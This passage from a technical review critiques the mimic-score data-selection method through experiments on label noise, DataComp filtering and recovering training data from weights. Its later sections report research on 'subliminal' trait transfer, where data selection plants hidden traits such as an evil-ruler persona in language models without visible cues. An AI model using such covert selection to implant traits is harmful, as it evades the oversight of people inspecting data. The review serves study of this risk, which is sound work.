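Huang and colleagues tested whether the results depend on which good reference model is chosen. In the test mentioned earlier, they used reference models from five random seeds, and half the labels in the new model's training data were wrong. Across the seeds, accuracy varied by 2.8 points on DTD, 1.5 points on Oxford-IIIT Pet, and less than half a point on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. On DTD and Oxford-IIIT Pet, one seed did best and the other four were almost level. The researchers conclude that performance is consistent "regardless of which high-performing reference model is used".

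The test covers only the easier case. Huang and colleagues describe the five references as lying in "distinct regions of the weight space", but all of them started from the same pretrained ViT-B/16. The seed could change the starting weights of the new final layer, but not the initial features. Training a final layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so different seeds should produce similar weights, and we would expect stable results. Testing the harder case would require several CLIP models of similar quality, each pretrained from a different random start.

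### Aiming at a run's own final weights

Another way to study the idea is to remove the problem of arrangement altogether, by using the weights that a training run eventually reaches as its target. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, did this for language models. They define the contribution of a training step Δ as the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the final weights:

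$$\lVert\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\langle\Delta,\,\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_t\rangle - \lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

This is close to the mimic score. In the earlier example, a step on sample A alone moves the model from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1), and the squared distance to (3, 4) falls from 25 to 23.05. The contribution is therefore 1.95, with 2 from the first term and −0.05 from the second. For a plain gradient step on one sample, the first term is the mimic score times twice the learning rate times the length of the target vector. The second is a small penalty for long steps. When a batch contains several samples, Nishida and colleagues divide the penalty among them.

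They applied the measure to 18 training runs from Pythia and PolyPythia, two public families of language models with 154 saved checkpoints per run. Six of the runs cover model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and the other twelve vary the random starting weights, the order of the data or both. Checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart, so the scores are approximate. In a check on the smallest model, the rank correlation between these scores and the exact values rose from 0.59 early in training to 0.95 late. Like the mimic score, the calculation leaves out the optimiser's rescaling of each step.

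In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the kinds of text that helped most changed during training. Early on, science and computing texts made up much of the lowest-scoring 5%, and literature scored relatively well. Later, literature became more common at the bottom and technical text more common at the top. Models with 410 million weights or more showed a similar shift among the lowest scorers, but in the two smallest models the share of technical text at the bottom rose toward the end of training. No trend among the highest scorers held for all six sizes. Changing only the random starting weights made little difference.

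The quality of the books didn't change halfway through training, so the score partly measures what suits the model at that moment. Which subjects a filter keeps could therefore depend on when the scores are collected. Early scores might favour novels and later ones technical papers.

The share of samples that pulled the 1.4-billion-weight model away from its final weights also rose, from around 0–1% for most of the first 70,000 steps to 8–10% near the end, at step 143,000. All of these samples were in the data that produced the final model, so a negative score is weak evidence that a sample is bad, even when the target is the model's own final weights.

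Nishida and colleagues also tested how much the choice of target matters. At five points in training, beginning at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, they rescored the same samples with an earlier checkpoint as the target. The table compares the new rankings with those for the final weights. Its last column gives the average expected if rankings stayed the same when the model had not yet reached the target checkpoint and reversed exactly when it had already passed it.

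| Target checkpoint | Mean rank correlation | Points already past the target | Correlation if rankings simply reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.566 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Step 70,000 | −0.174 | 3 of 5 | −0.2 |
| Step 30,000 | −0.554 | 4 of 5 | −0.6 |

The match is close enough to suggest that much of the disagreement comes from pointing the model back toward an earlier checkpoint. The rankings are probably less sensitive to the choice among later checkpoints than the raw correlations suggest, but they still differ. With step 30,000 as the target, the top 5% of samples overlapped by only 6.4% on average, so even at the one point before that step, the two lists shared at most about a third of their samples.

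This is encouraging for a reference from later in the same training run. But the final weights in this study share the run's starting point and arrangement of units, and training does reach them. None of this is guaranteed when the reference is a public CLIP model. The PolyPythia checkpoints would allow a direct test of this harder case, by scoring the samples in one run against the final weights of another.

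## What happened when the score was tried?

Grad-Mimic clearly helped image classifiers learn from data with many wrong labels, at least when the reference model had learned from correct labels. The gains on web data were much smaller. As a filter, the mimic score did about as well as a few hand-written rules and much worse than the CLIP score. Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (2025), and the 2026 version added more.

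### Learning from wrong labels

The label-noise experiments used six image sets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), STL10 (10 kinds of object), Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog), Flowers102 and DTD. Huang and colleagues made 40%, 50% or 60% of the training labels wrong, then trained only the last layer of a ViT-B/16 on the result. The reference model for each set was another ViT-B/16, trained on the same images with correct labels. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over the six sets.

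| Method | 40% wrong | 50% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 72.09 | 69.46 | 66.40 |
| Gradient length only (GraNd) | 58.71 | 53.36 | 47.40 |
| Excess loss (Rho-Loss) | 75.36 | 73.77 | 71.93 |
| Grad-Mimic | 75.80 | 74.53 | 73.01 |

The reference models averaged 79.3%, so Grad-Mimic recovered about half of the accuracy that the wrong labels cost. Flowers102 accounts for much of the average gain. At 40% noise, accuracy there rose from 28.6% to 42.8%, while the other five sets gained between 0.9 and 2.8 points. (Two of the averages for 60% noise are slightly off. The six individual results average 72.67 for Grad-Mimic and 66.90 for ordinary training, which shrinks the lead from 6.6 points to 5.8.)

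GraNd gives more weight to samples with longer gradients, regardless of direction, and it did far worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because a wrong label usually produces a large loss and therefore a long gradient. The mimic score multiplies the same length by a cosine, so Grad-Mimic's advantage must come from accounting for the gradient's direction.

The experiment shows that a reference model's last layer holds usable information about which labels are right, but it isn't a realistic use of the method, because a developer who had correct labels for all these images would train on them. Huang and colleagues also ran a more realistic version on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, in which the reference model learned from a separate, clean part of the data. With half the labels wrong, Grad-Mimic reached 93.4% and 75.8%, compared with 92.1% and 74.4% for ordinary training. On both sets, this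 gain was more than half of the original one.

The lead over Rho-Loss, which favours samples that the reference predicts better than the new model does, is less secure. Grad-Mimic wins 17 of the 18 comparisons, usually by less than a point, and loses by 0.02 on CIFAR10 at 60% noise, although Huang and colleagues write that it wins on every data set at every noise level. The earlier test with five reference seeds, which also had half the labels wrong, gives some idea of how much luck matters. It produced five Grad-Mimic results on each of five image sets. All 25 are higher than the published result for ordinary training on the same set, but only three are higher than the published result for Rho-Loss.

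This comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody reran Rho-Loss with the same five references. The settings may also have differed slightly, since Grad-Mimic's result in the main experiment is higher than all five of its seed results on every set. Still, the improvement over ordinary training looks reliable, but the difference between Grad-Mimic and Rho-Loss is small enough to be chance.

In another comparison, Huang and colleagues replaced the target vector with a gradient from a small, correctly labelled validation set of 1 to 20 images per class. Half the training labels were again wrong. More validation images helped, but Grad-Mimic performed better even against 20 per class (over 2,000 labelled images for Flowers102). The two methods did not use the same information, however. For CIFAR100, Grad-Mimic's reference model was trained on 50,000 correct labels, 25 times as many as the largest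 validation set contained.

### Finding the wrong labels

In the label-noise experiments, the job of Grad-Mimic's filter was to remove the images with wrong labels. In the 2025 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues compared the 1/b threshold and k-means with a Gaussian mixture, which fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assigns each sample to one of them. The F1 for finding wrong labels varied over the 18 combinations of data set and noise level:

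| Way of splitting the scores | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1/b | 85.1 | 98.4 |
| k-means | 76.7 | 98.6 |
| Gaussian mixture | 88.6 | 98.4 |

Most of these results are very good, but a high F1 is easier to get when many labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong and a filter flags every image. It finds all the wrong labels, and 60% of its flags are right, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75, or 75 on this scale. On DTD at that noise level, k-means scored 77.2, hardly better than flagging everything, while the Gaussian mixture scored 95.7.

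No method was best everywhere. On CIFAR10 at 60% noise, k-means scored 97.6 and the Gaussian mixture 88.6. A developer with real data wouldn't know which labels were wrong, so they would have no direct way to tell which method to trust.

Artificial errors are also easier to find than many real ones. If someone labels a photograph of a cat as a truck, a good reference model will give that label a very low probability. Human annotators are more likely to confuse two similar breeds, and the reference model may well make the same mistake.

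Huang and colleagues suggest using the share of samples a filter keeps to estimate a data set's quality. In their experiments, this share had a correlation of −0.903 with the share of wrong labels. The main experiments cover only 18 combinations of data set and noise level, with only three noise levels. The correlation also adds little to the F1 results, because any filter that removes nearly all the wrong labels and few of the right ones will keep a share of samples close to the share that is correctly labeled.

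They also tried the score on CIFAR100 with no wrong labels. They ranked the images by mimic score and trained new models on the top part of the ranking. These models did better than models trained on random subsets of the same size, and dropping the lowest-ranked 20% of images did not reduce accuracy. This was true for both ViT-B/16, which had supplied the scores, and the larger ViT-L/14. So a small model can apparently choose data for a bigger one, even though the score requires two models of the same architecture. Most uses of a filter on clean data would need this kind of result, and it would be good to see it on more than one data set.

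### When every layer is trained

In a second version of the label-noise experiments, Huang and colleagues trained the whole network but still computed the scores from the last layer alone. On average, Grad-Mimic again beat ordinary training, by 72.7% to 69.7% at 40% noise. The results for individual data sets at higher noise are much less consistent.

| Image set | Ordinary, 50% wrong | Grad-Mimic, 50% wrong | Ordinary, 60% wrong | Grad-Mimic, 60% wrong |
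|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 86.69 | 89.07 | 82.01 | 66.41 |
| CIFAR100 | 63.77 | 74.31 | 59.28 | 24.02 |
| STL10 | 58.57 | 71.85 | 49.98 | 83.09 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 64.62 | 78.30 | 55.63 | 73.34 |
| Flowers102 | 55.90 | 56.46 | 39.84 | 44.27 |
| DTD | 42.02 | 42.82 | 33.24 | 33.83 |
| Average | 61.93 | 68.60 | 53.33 | 54.16 |

With 60% of the labels wrong, Grad-Mimic scored 35 points lower than ordinary training on CIFAR100 and 33 points higher on STL10. These two results nearly cancel, leaving Grad-Mimic with an average lead of 0.8 points, which is almost no help in predicting how it would do on a new data set.

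Some of this is probably instability in training. Grad-Mimic's accuracy on STL10 was 72% at both 40% and 50% noise, but rose to 83% at 60%. The rival methods failed too. AGRA, which discards samples whose gradients disagree with those of another random batch, scored below 1% on Flowers102 at all three noise levels. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so we can't tell how often such failures happen.

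The convexity argument for the mimic score applies when the new model and the reference have the same features. Training every layer changes those features, which is a reason to expect the score to work less well. Grad-Mimic's two large failures were on the CIFAR sets, which have at least ten times as many training images as DTD, Oxford-IIIT Pet and STL10, so the features had many more steps in which to drift apart. Drift is only a guess at the cause, since the same two sets gave good results at 50% noise.

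### Reweighting web data

For the harder test, Huang and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on DataComp's small and medium pools, from which they could download 10.7 million and 101.9 million pairs. The reference was the public CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B. The scores below come from the last layer of the image encoder, and the last column averages all 38 tasks.

| Pool and method | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Retrieval | All tasks |
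|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| Small, Grad-Mimic | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.118 | 0.146 |
| Medium, ordinary | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.254 |
| Medium, Grad-Mimic | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.216 | 0.258 |

Most of the gain was in VTAB, a collection of varied image-classification tasks. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 2.6% on the small pool and fell slightly on the medium one. At 2.6%, the small models can barely recognise anything, and some of the tasks have so few possible answers that a weak model's accuracy depends a good deal on luck.

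The 0.146 is also the best of ten runs, which covered five temperatures and both encoders. All ten beat the ordinary model's 0.131, with an average of about 0.140, and that is more convincing than one good run. But all ten were compared with the same ordinary run, so if that run scored low by chance, every comparison makes Grad-Mimic look better than it is.

The 0.004 improvement on the medium pool is hard to distinguish from no improvement because it comes from one run of each method. The 20.7% cut in training steps on that pool is more interesting. It removes roughly 6,500 of the 31,250 steps in a full run, though each step takes longer.

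### The score as a filter

Huang and colleagues then used the scores from their best reweighted runs to choose data for new CLIP models, which they trained in the ordinary way. They compared this filter with DataComp's basic rules (on caption length, image size and language) and with CLIP scores from OpenAI's original ViT-B/32.

| Filter | Small pool, pairs kept | Small pool, average | Medium pool, pairs kept | Medium pool, average |
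|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7M | 0.131 | 101.9M | 0.254 |
| Basic rules | 3M | 0.141 | 30M | 0.267 |
| Mimic score, top 30% | 3M | 0.135 | 29M | 0.268 |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 3M | 0.165 | 30M | 0.321 |
| CLIP score, then drop lowest mimic scores | 2.6–2.7M | 0.163–0.164 | 25.3–28.1M | 0.322–0.323 |

The mimic score and the hand-written rules are more fairly described as about equal, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the mimic score is better at both scales. At the medium scale, it led by only 0.001, and the rules did better on ImageNet (0.209 against 0.192) and retrieval (0.232 against 0.218). At the small scale, filtering by the mimic score did better only when it kept the top 35% of the pool, which gave 0.143. It did worse than the rules when both kept the same number of pairs.

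The tie is less surprising given what the score removes. The lowest-scoring pairs often had captions of only one or two words, or captions longer than the 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) that CLIP can process. Some had blank images or pictures that resembled captchas. Huang and colleagues reasonably point out that the score found these pairs without specific rules for detecting them. But a rule about caption length finds many of the same pairs with almost no computation.

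The comparison with the CLIP score is more important, and the mimic score does much worse. Filtering by CLIP score gained 0.067 over the unfiltered medium pool, compared with 0.014 for the mimic score. The argument about public weights and private data doesn't give the mimic score an advantage over the CLIP score, because computing CLIP scores also requires only published weights. Huang and colleagues could have used their reference model to compute CLIP scores. Comparing that filter with the mimic-score filter would show which method gets more out of the same model. The gap might have been even wider, since the reference model had learned from more data than OpenAI's CLIP.

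Filtering by mimic score as well as CLIP score barely changed the average. On the medium pool, Huang and colleagues took the 30 million pairs with the highest CLIP scores and dropped those whose mimic scores were in the lowest 5%, 10% or 30% of the pool. The largest cut removed 4.7 million pairs and raised the average from 0.321 to 0.322. On the small pool, the same procedure lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.163 or 0.164.

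Huang and colleagues describe the medium result as an improved model with 4.7 million fewer samples. The improvement is tiny, and on DataComp a smaller set doesn't shorten training. Removing 16% of the selected pairs without any harm may be useful, but we can't tell whether the mimic score picked the right ones without knowing what happens if we remove the same number at random or raise the CLIP-score threshold.

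The number of pairs removed also suggests that the two scores partly agree. If they were unrelated, about 9 million of the 30 million CLIP-selected pairs should have been in the lowest 30% by mimic score, rather than 4.7 million. The agreement seems to reverse in the lowest 5%, which contained 1.9 million CLIP-selected pairs when chance would give 1.5 million. Gradient length may be part of the reason, because a pair with a long gradient that points slightly the wrong way gets a lower score than a worthless pair with a short one.

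Huang and colleagues also report that a data set's average mimic score predicts how well a model trained on it performs. They compared data sets chosen by several CLIP-based filters and by the filter then ranked first on DataComp, and found a correlation of 0.958 between average score and performance gain. But they compared only a few data sets, which came from pools of two different sizes. If there were six, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.996.

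The filter results give a stronger reason for doubt. The top 30% by mimic score should have a higher average score than almost any other set of that size. If the average score predicted performance in general, this set should have produced one of the best models. Instead it gave 0.268, while the CLIP-score set of about the same size gave 0.321. The correlation may hold among sets chosen by other filters, but it fails when the mimic score is used to choose the set. This problem is common with quality proxies, so a high correlation across existing data sets doesn't show that a score will work as a filter.

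### Weaker reference models

A strong reference model may not exist for a new subject, so Huang and colleagues tested weaker ones. In the image-classification experiments, they added random noise to the reference's weights. Grad-Mimic still beat ordinary training when the noise was heavy, and the new model was sometimes more accurate than the noisy reference. They take this as evidence that Grad-Mimic does more than make one model copy another.

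That seems right, but random noise is a mild kind of damage. With 100 classes, the last layer of ViT-B/16 has 76,800 weights. In a space that large, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given gradient, with a cosine of typically about 1/277, or one over the square root of the number of weights. If the noise vector is as long as the target vector, a gradient whose cosine with the target is only 0.05 would still get about 14 times as much of its score from the target as from the noise. A reference model that had learned the same mistake from thousands of samples would be a harder test, because its errors would line up with the gradients of other samples that contain that mistake.

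One CLIP experiment used a reference model trained on 3.5 million samples instead of 1.3 billion. On the small pool, the average fell from 0.146 to 0.140, but ordinary training scored only 0.131. So a reference trained on about 370 times less data kept 60% of the gain over ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues see this as good news for developers without a strong model. It may be, but it could also mean that the reference matters less than the theory suggests. In these experiments, small-scale models trained on 3 to 4 million pairs averaged between 0.135 and 0.165. If the weaker reference performed similarly, it was hardly better than the model it was guiding. Running Grad-Mimic toward random weights would show how much of the gain comes from the part of the score that doesn't involve the reference.

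### Missing images, single runs and later work

DataComp distributes links to images instead of the images, and many links no longer work. Huang and colleagues warn that their results may therefore not be comparable with the benchmark's public ranking. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 22.3% of the medium pool's links were dead by June 2024. The small pool originally had 12.8 million pairs. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) recovered 11.49 million of them, while Kang, Li and colleagues recovered only 8.77 million in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026). Comparisons within one paper are still fair if every filter started from the same downloaded pool, but differences of a few thousandths between papers mean very little.

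The lack of repeated runs is easier to fix. Kang and colleagues needed about two hours to train a small-scale model on one H100 graphics processor, and two more to evaluate it. Five ordinary runs would take less than a day and show how much the average varies by chance. Grad-Mimic would take longer because of the separate gradients. Their paper also describes a competing approach, in which an AI coding agent wrote and tested its own filters. Within ten attempts, the agent beat their strongest baseline for the small pool, which kept the top 30% by CLIP score.

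Huang and colleagues did not test the two larger DataComp scales, with 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. The gain from reweighting shrank from 0.015 to 0.004 between the small and medium pools, so there is no good reason to assume it would persist in a pool ten times larger. They also report no experiments on pretraining language models, where data filtering matters at least as much as it does for CLIP. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

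The closest thing to a test on text comes from the same lab. In *WARP*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on known mixtures of text categories, then tried to recover the mixtures from the weights. They computed mimic scores for sample texts from each category, assuming that the categories a model had trained on most would score highest. The error is the average difference between a category's estimated and true share.

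| Method | Error, BERT | Error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Compare losses before and after fine-tuning | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Mimic scores at real training checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Mimic scores at points on a straight line | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Straight-line scores plus a trained network | 0.047 | 0.104 |

Along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, the scores were clearly informative, and a small neural network trained to interpret them gave the best estimates. At checkpoints from real training, where Grad-Mimic computes its scores, the scores alone did no better than guessing equal shares, and for BERT they did worse. The researchers attributed this to noise in real training runs, and adding a trained network reduced the errors to 0.074 and 0.121. Identifying what a model has trained on is a different task from identifying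 useful data, so this isn't direct evidence against Grad-Mimic. But the raw scores from real training were hard to interpret even under favourable conditions, with the original and fine-tuned models sharing the same starting weights.

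## Does the score favour data like the reference model's own?

*WARP* assumed that samples like a model's training data should point toward that model's weights. If this is true, a mimic-score filter tends to choose data resembling the reference model's training set. That is partly the aim, since Huang and colleagues want to benefit from good data that companies don't publish. But the filter could also reproduce the preferences of whoever chose that data.

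### The overlap test

Huang and colleagues tested this on DataComp's small pool. They built training sets with three existing filters and trained a CLIP model on each. They then used each model as the reference for a Grad-Mimic run on the whole pool. From each run, they took as many top-scoring pairs as the reference had trained on and counted how many were in the reference's training set.

| Filter that chose the reference's training set | Overlap with random pairs | Overlap with top-scoring pairs |
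|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (ViT-B/32), top 30% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| CLIP score (ViT-L/14), top 30% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| Top-ranked DataComp filter of 2023 | 28.4% | 42.6% |

In the last row, a pair from the reference model's training set had a 42.6% chance of being among the top scorers. For a pair from outside the set, the chance works out at about 23%. So the score carries information about the training set, although more than half of the top scorers came from outside it.

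The overlap may arise because the weights hold traces of the particular pairs that produced them, or because the score favours clean, well-matched pairs in general, which all three filters were also meant to select. A reference trained on a random part of the pool would help to separate these explanations, because its training pairs would be no better than the rest, so any overlap above chance would have to come from the training itself. Huang and colleagues didn't run this control. It is essential for membership inference (working out whether a model trained on a given sample), which they present as a possible use of the result. The control matters less to a developer choosing data, because the selected set will resemble the reference's training data either way.

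### Finding a substitute for secret data

Stronger evidence comes from language models, where the reference and the new model can share their starting weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues consider a company that has published a model before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. Their method, SELECT, searches other text for a substitute. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and looks for texts whose combined training steps would move the weights in that direction.

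In the main test, the secret data was AG News, a set of news stories on four topics, and the model was a version of GPT-2. The pool was 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model assigned each one a topic. SELECT then calculated last-layer gradients at several points between the original and fine-tuned weights and chose 1,000 passages. The researchers trained the original model on those passages and tested it on real news stories. They repeated the test with DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

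| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 best-aligned passages | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Best-aligned, equal numbers per class | 61.2% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| 10,000 real examples | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

On AG News, SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data. Of the other two sets, it closed about 40% of the gap on one and a third on the other.

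Only part of the gain came from the gradients, because the fine-tuned model also supplied the labels. Random passages with the model's labels raised accuracy 40 points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four topics, and using the gradients to choose passages added another 14 points.

The passages SELECT chose were useful substitutes for the news stories but did not closely resemble them. Morris and colleagues used vectors that represent sentences to measure how far apart two sets of texts are in meaning. The distance from the real data was 1.07 for SELECT's passages and 1.11 for random ones. In a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685 when real examples replaced all the selected ones. A filter can therefore favour texts that have the same effect in training as the reference model's data, even if a person would see little resemblance between them.

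Simply choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity sometimes works nearly as well as SELECT. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The researchers also fine-tuned two Llama models on general web text and measured their perplexity. The smaller model scored 2.61 with SELECT's choices and 2.63 with the lowest-perplexity texts. The gap was wider for the larger model, which scored 2.30 with SELECT's choices and 2.76 with the lowest-perplexity texts.

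### Why the best samples can make a bad set

Models trained on the passages that individually aligned best with the target did worse than models trained on random passages on all three classification sets. Morris and colleagues suggest this happened because the best-aligned passages were too similar to one another.

Suppose the target vector is (4, 4). Two sports stories each have a negative gradient of (4, 1), and a business story has (0, 3). The mimic score is 3.5 for each sports story and 2.1 for the business story, so a filter that keeps the top two keeps both sports stories. Together they push the model by (8, 2), well away from the target direction. One sports story and the business story would add up to (4, 4), the same as the target vector.

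SELECT avoids this by building the set greedily. It chooses one passage, then adds the passage that best complements it, and continues by comparing each candidate with the running total. This doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but trying every combination of 1,000 passages would be infeasible.

(The formula in the paper leaves out something important. It adds up the dot products with the target vector, and on that measure the two sports stories still win, by 40 to 32. Greedy selection can only help if it judges the direction of the total or limits its length.)

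The best-aligned passages did worse partly because they had too many examples of some classes. Requiring equal numbers per class raised accuracy on AG News from 48.0% to 61.2%, which closed three quarters of the gap with random passages. On IMDB, the balanced set beat the random one by 2.5 points, although the paper's text says the balanced set did worse on all three datasets.

Any filter that scores samples one at a time, such as a CLIP score or a quality classifier, can also overvalue repetitive data. The fiftieth report on a football match gets about the same score as the first, even though it adds much less. Removing duplicates beforehand eliminates copies, but it leaves fifty differently worded reports that all move the model's weights in the same direction.

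The risk should be lower when a filter keeps more of the pool. In the SELECT test, the filter kept a tenth of a small pool, and the model then trained on that subset for up to 100 passes. Grad-Mimic's filter kept 30% of a pool of about 100 million pairs and still did better than no filter, so redundancy didn't cancel the benefit there.

Grad-Mimic's first stage also has some protection, because it recalculates the target vector at every step. In the example, a full step on one sports story leaves a target vector of (0, 3). If the gradients don't change, the other sports story then scores only 1 and the business story scores 3. The second stage loses most of this protection, because the two sports stories have similar total scores over a whole run, so the filter tends to keep or drop them together.

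### Recovering the mixture from the weights

*WARP* works with whole categories of text, so it can help test whether a reference model favours the subjects most common in its training data. Huang and colleagues got the smallest errors on average by feeding the mimic scores to a trained network, but the results for individual sets are more mixed. The table shows the average error in a category's share, using the straight-line scores.

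| Model and texts | Guess equal shares | Compare losses | Mimic scores alone | Scores plus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI (3 categories) | 0.220 | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| BERT, AG News (4) | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.031 |
| BERT, Yelp (5) | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| BERT, Yahoo (10) | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| GPT-2, SNLI (3) | 0.220 | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.106 |
| GPT-2, AG News (4) | 0.179 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.115 |
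| GPT-2, Yelp (5) | 0.149 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| GPT-2, Yahoo (10) | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Comparing each text's loss before and after fine-tuning beat the mimic scores alone in six of the eight cases, and beat the version with the network in four. The network also had to be trained on 32 other fine-tuned models with known mixtures, which the loss comparison doesn't need. On GPT-2 and AG News, the scores alone were slightly worse than guessing equal shares.

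Longer fine-tuning seemed to make the raw scores less informative. In another test on GPT-2 and AG News, their error rose from 0.175 after 9 passes through the data to 0.193 after 18, which is worse than the 0.179 from guessing equal shares. The error of the version with the network stayed between 0.124 and 0.147. The effect of longer fine-tuning could matter in practice because companies often train the models they release for a long time.

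A reference model trained mostly on sports stories therefore tends to give sports stories higher scores, at least when the two models share their starting weights. But the tendency is noisy, and a filter that uses the raw scores has no trained network to correct them.

### What a filtered reference can pass on

The reference model in the main DataComp experiments was trained on DataComp-1B, whose pairs Gadre and colleagues chose partly by CLIP score. An older CLIP model therefore influenced what the reference learned, and the reference's weights then influenced which pairs got high mimic scores. If the first filter removed some groups of people more often than others, the reference learned from fewer examples of those groups, and its weights may be less reliable for scoring samples that show them.

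This casts doubt on one piece of evidence for the mimic score. Huang and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs tend to have high CLIP scores, while about half of the pairs in the bottom 30% have CLIP scores below 0.2. They take this as evidence that the mimic score identifies quality. But CLIP scores had helped to choose the reference model's training data, so the mimic score could also have inherited the agreement from that selection. It inherited at most part of it, given how much better the CLIP-score filter did.

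Someone could measure this directly by training two reference models on datasets that differ in one known way, such as the share of food photographs, and comparing how many food photographs remain after filtering with each model's scores. At DataComp's small scale, this would take fairly little compute.

Huang and colleagues accept that a biased reference model could produce a poor data set. They propose testing the model on a small, trusted benchmark before using it to score samples, which they note is much easier than building the large, clean validation set that some other methods need. This test should catch a badly trained model, but it is less likely to catch one that favours data like its own, because a model can do well on a benchmark and still have learned little about anything the benchmark leaves out.

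The choice of benchmark could hide the problem. The DataComp-1B filter favoured images like ImageNet's, so a model trained on the filtered data should do particularly well on ImageNet. A developer who used ImageNet as the trusted benchmark would then reward the preference they were trying to detect.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Developers used Perspective, an automatic scorer of toxic language, both to filter training text and to grade the models trained on it, so neither step could reveal its mistakes. An unrelated benchmark avoids this problem, but only helps with the groups and subjects it covers.

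### Traits that pass through selection

Selection can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the visible content of the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, worked with preference data, where each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. They described a trait with an instruction s, such as always to respond in Spanish, and used a language model to score every example:

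$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid s,p)}{P(r^-\mid s,p)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}.$$

The score is high if the instruction makes the model favour the preferred response more strongly. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples and trained a second model on them without the instruction. That model responded in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The same method also produced models that preferred a particular animal or adopted the persona of an evil ruler. According to lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026), the researchers first removed examples directly related to the trait.

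Their explanation is that almost every example pushes a model slightly toward or away from any given trait, and that small pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose each of 10,000 selected examples pushes toward Spanish by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1. That push is too small to detect in a single example. But the total push is 500, while the random variation in the total is only about 100 if the examples vary independently.

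The mimic score also ranks samples by a dot product with a direction, the target vector, which includes every difference between the reference and the new model, so any habit of the reference could influence the ranking a little. The risk is smaller than in these experiments for two reasons. Aden-Ali and colleagues deliberately targeted one trait, while the target vector combines many differences. They also expect selection to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning examples than on preference pairs, because they are often less diverse.

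The effect seems reliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reproduced it in five models, four of them unrelated to the model that chose the data. Training on the selected examples strengthened the trait more than training on random ones did.

An experiment with images is closer to ordinary filtering, because its selection rule doesn't mention the trait. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models to prefer owls and others to have no favourite animal. For each of 8,000 photographs, each group then chose from eight versions that differed only slightly in things like cropping, brightness and compression, keeping the one that made the human-written caption most likely. New models trained on the owl group's choices gave owls a higher probability when asked to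 pick from eight animals.

The change was usually too small to notice in conversation. In one of the four models, Qwen3-VL, the share of owl answers rose from 28.6% to 39.1%. In the others it rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and there was no consistent increase when the question didn't list the animals. The researchers had also deliberately trained a strong preference into the models that chose the images, so we don't know whether an ordinary, accidental bias would pass on the same way.

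None of the four tests between different base models met Kim and colleagues' criterion for transfer. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a similar limit for number sequences written by a model with a favourite animal. Students with a different base model did not reliably pick up the preference. Aden-Ali and colleagues' effect did cross between model families, so transfer doesn't always require shared weights. But the more accidental kind of transfer seems less likely for a CLIP model trained from scratch than for a model fine-tuned from the same base as its reference.

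### Several rounds of selection

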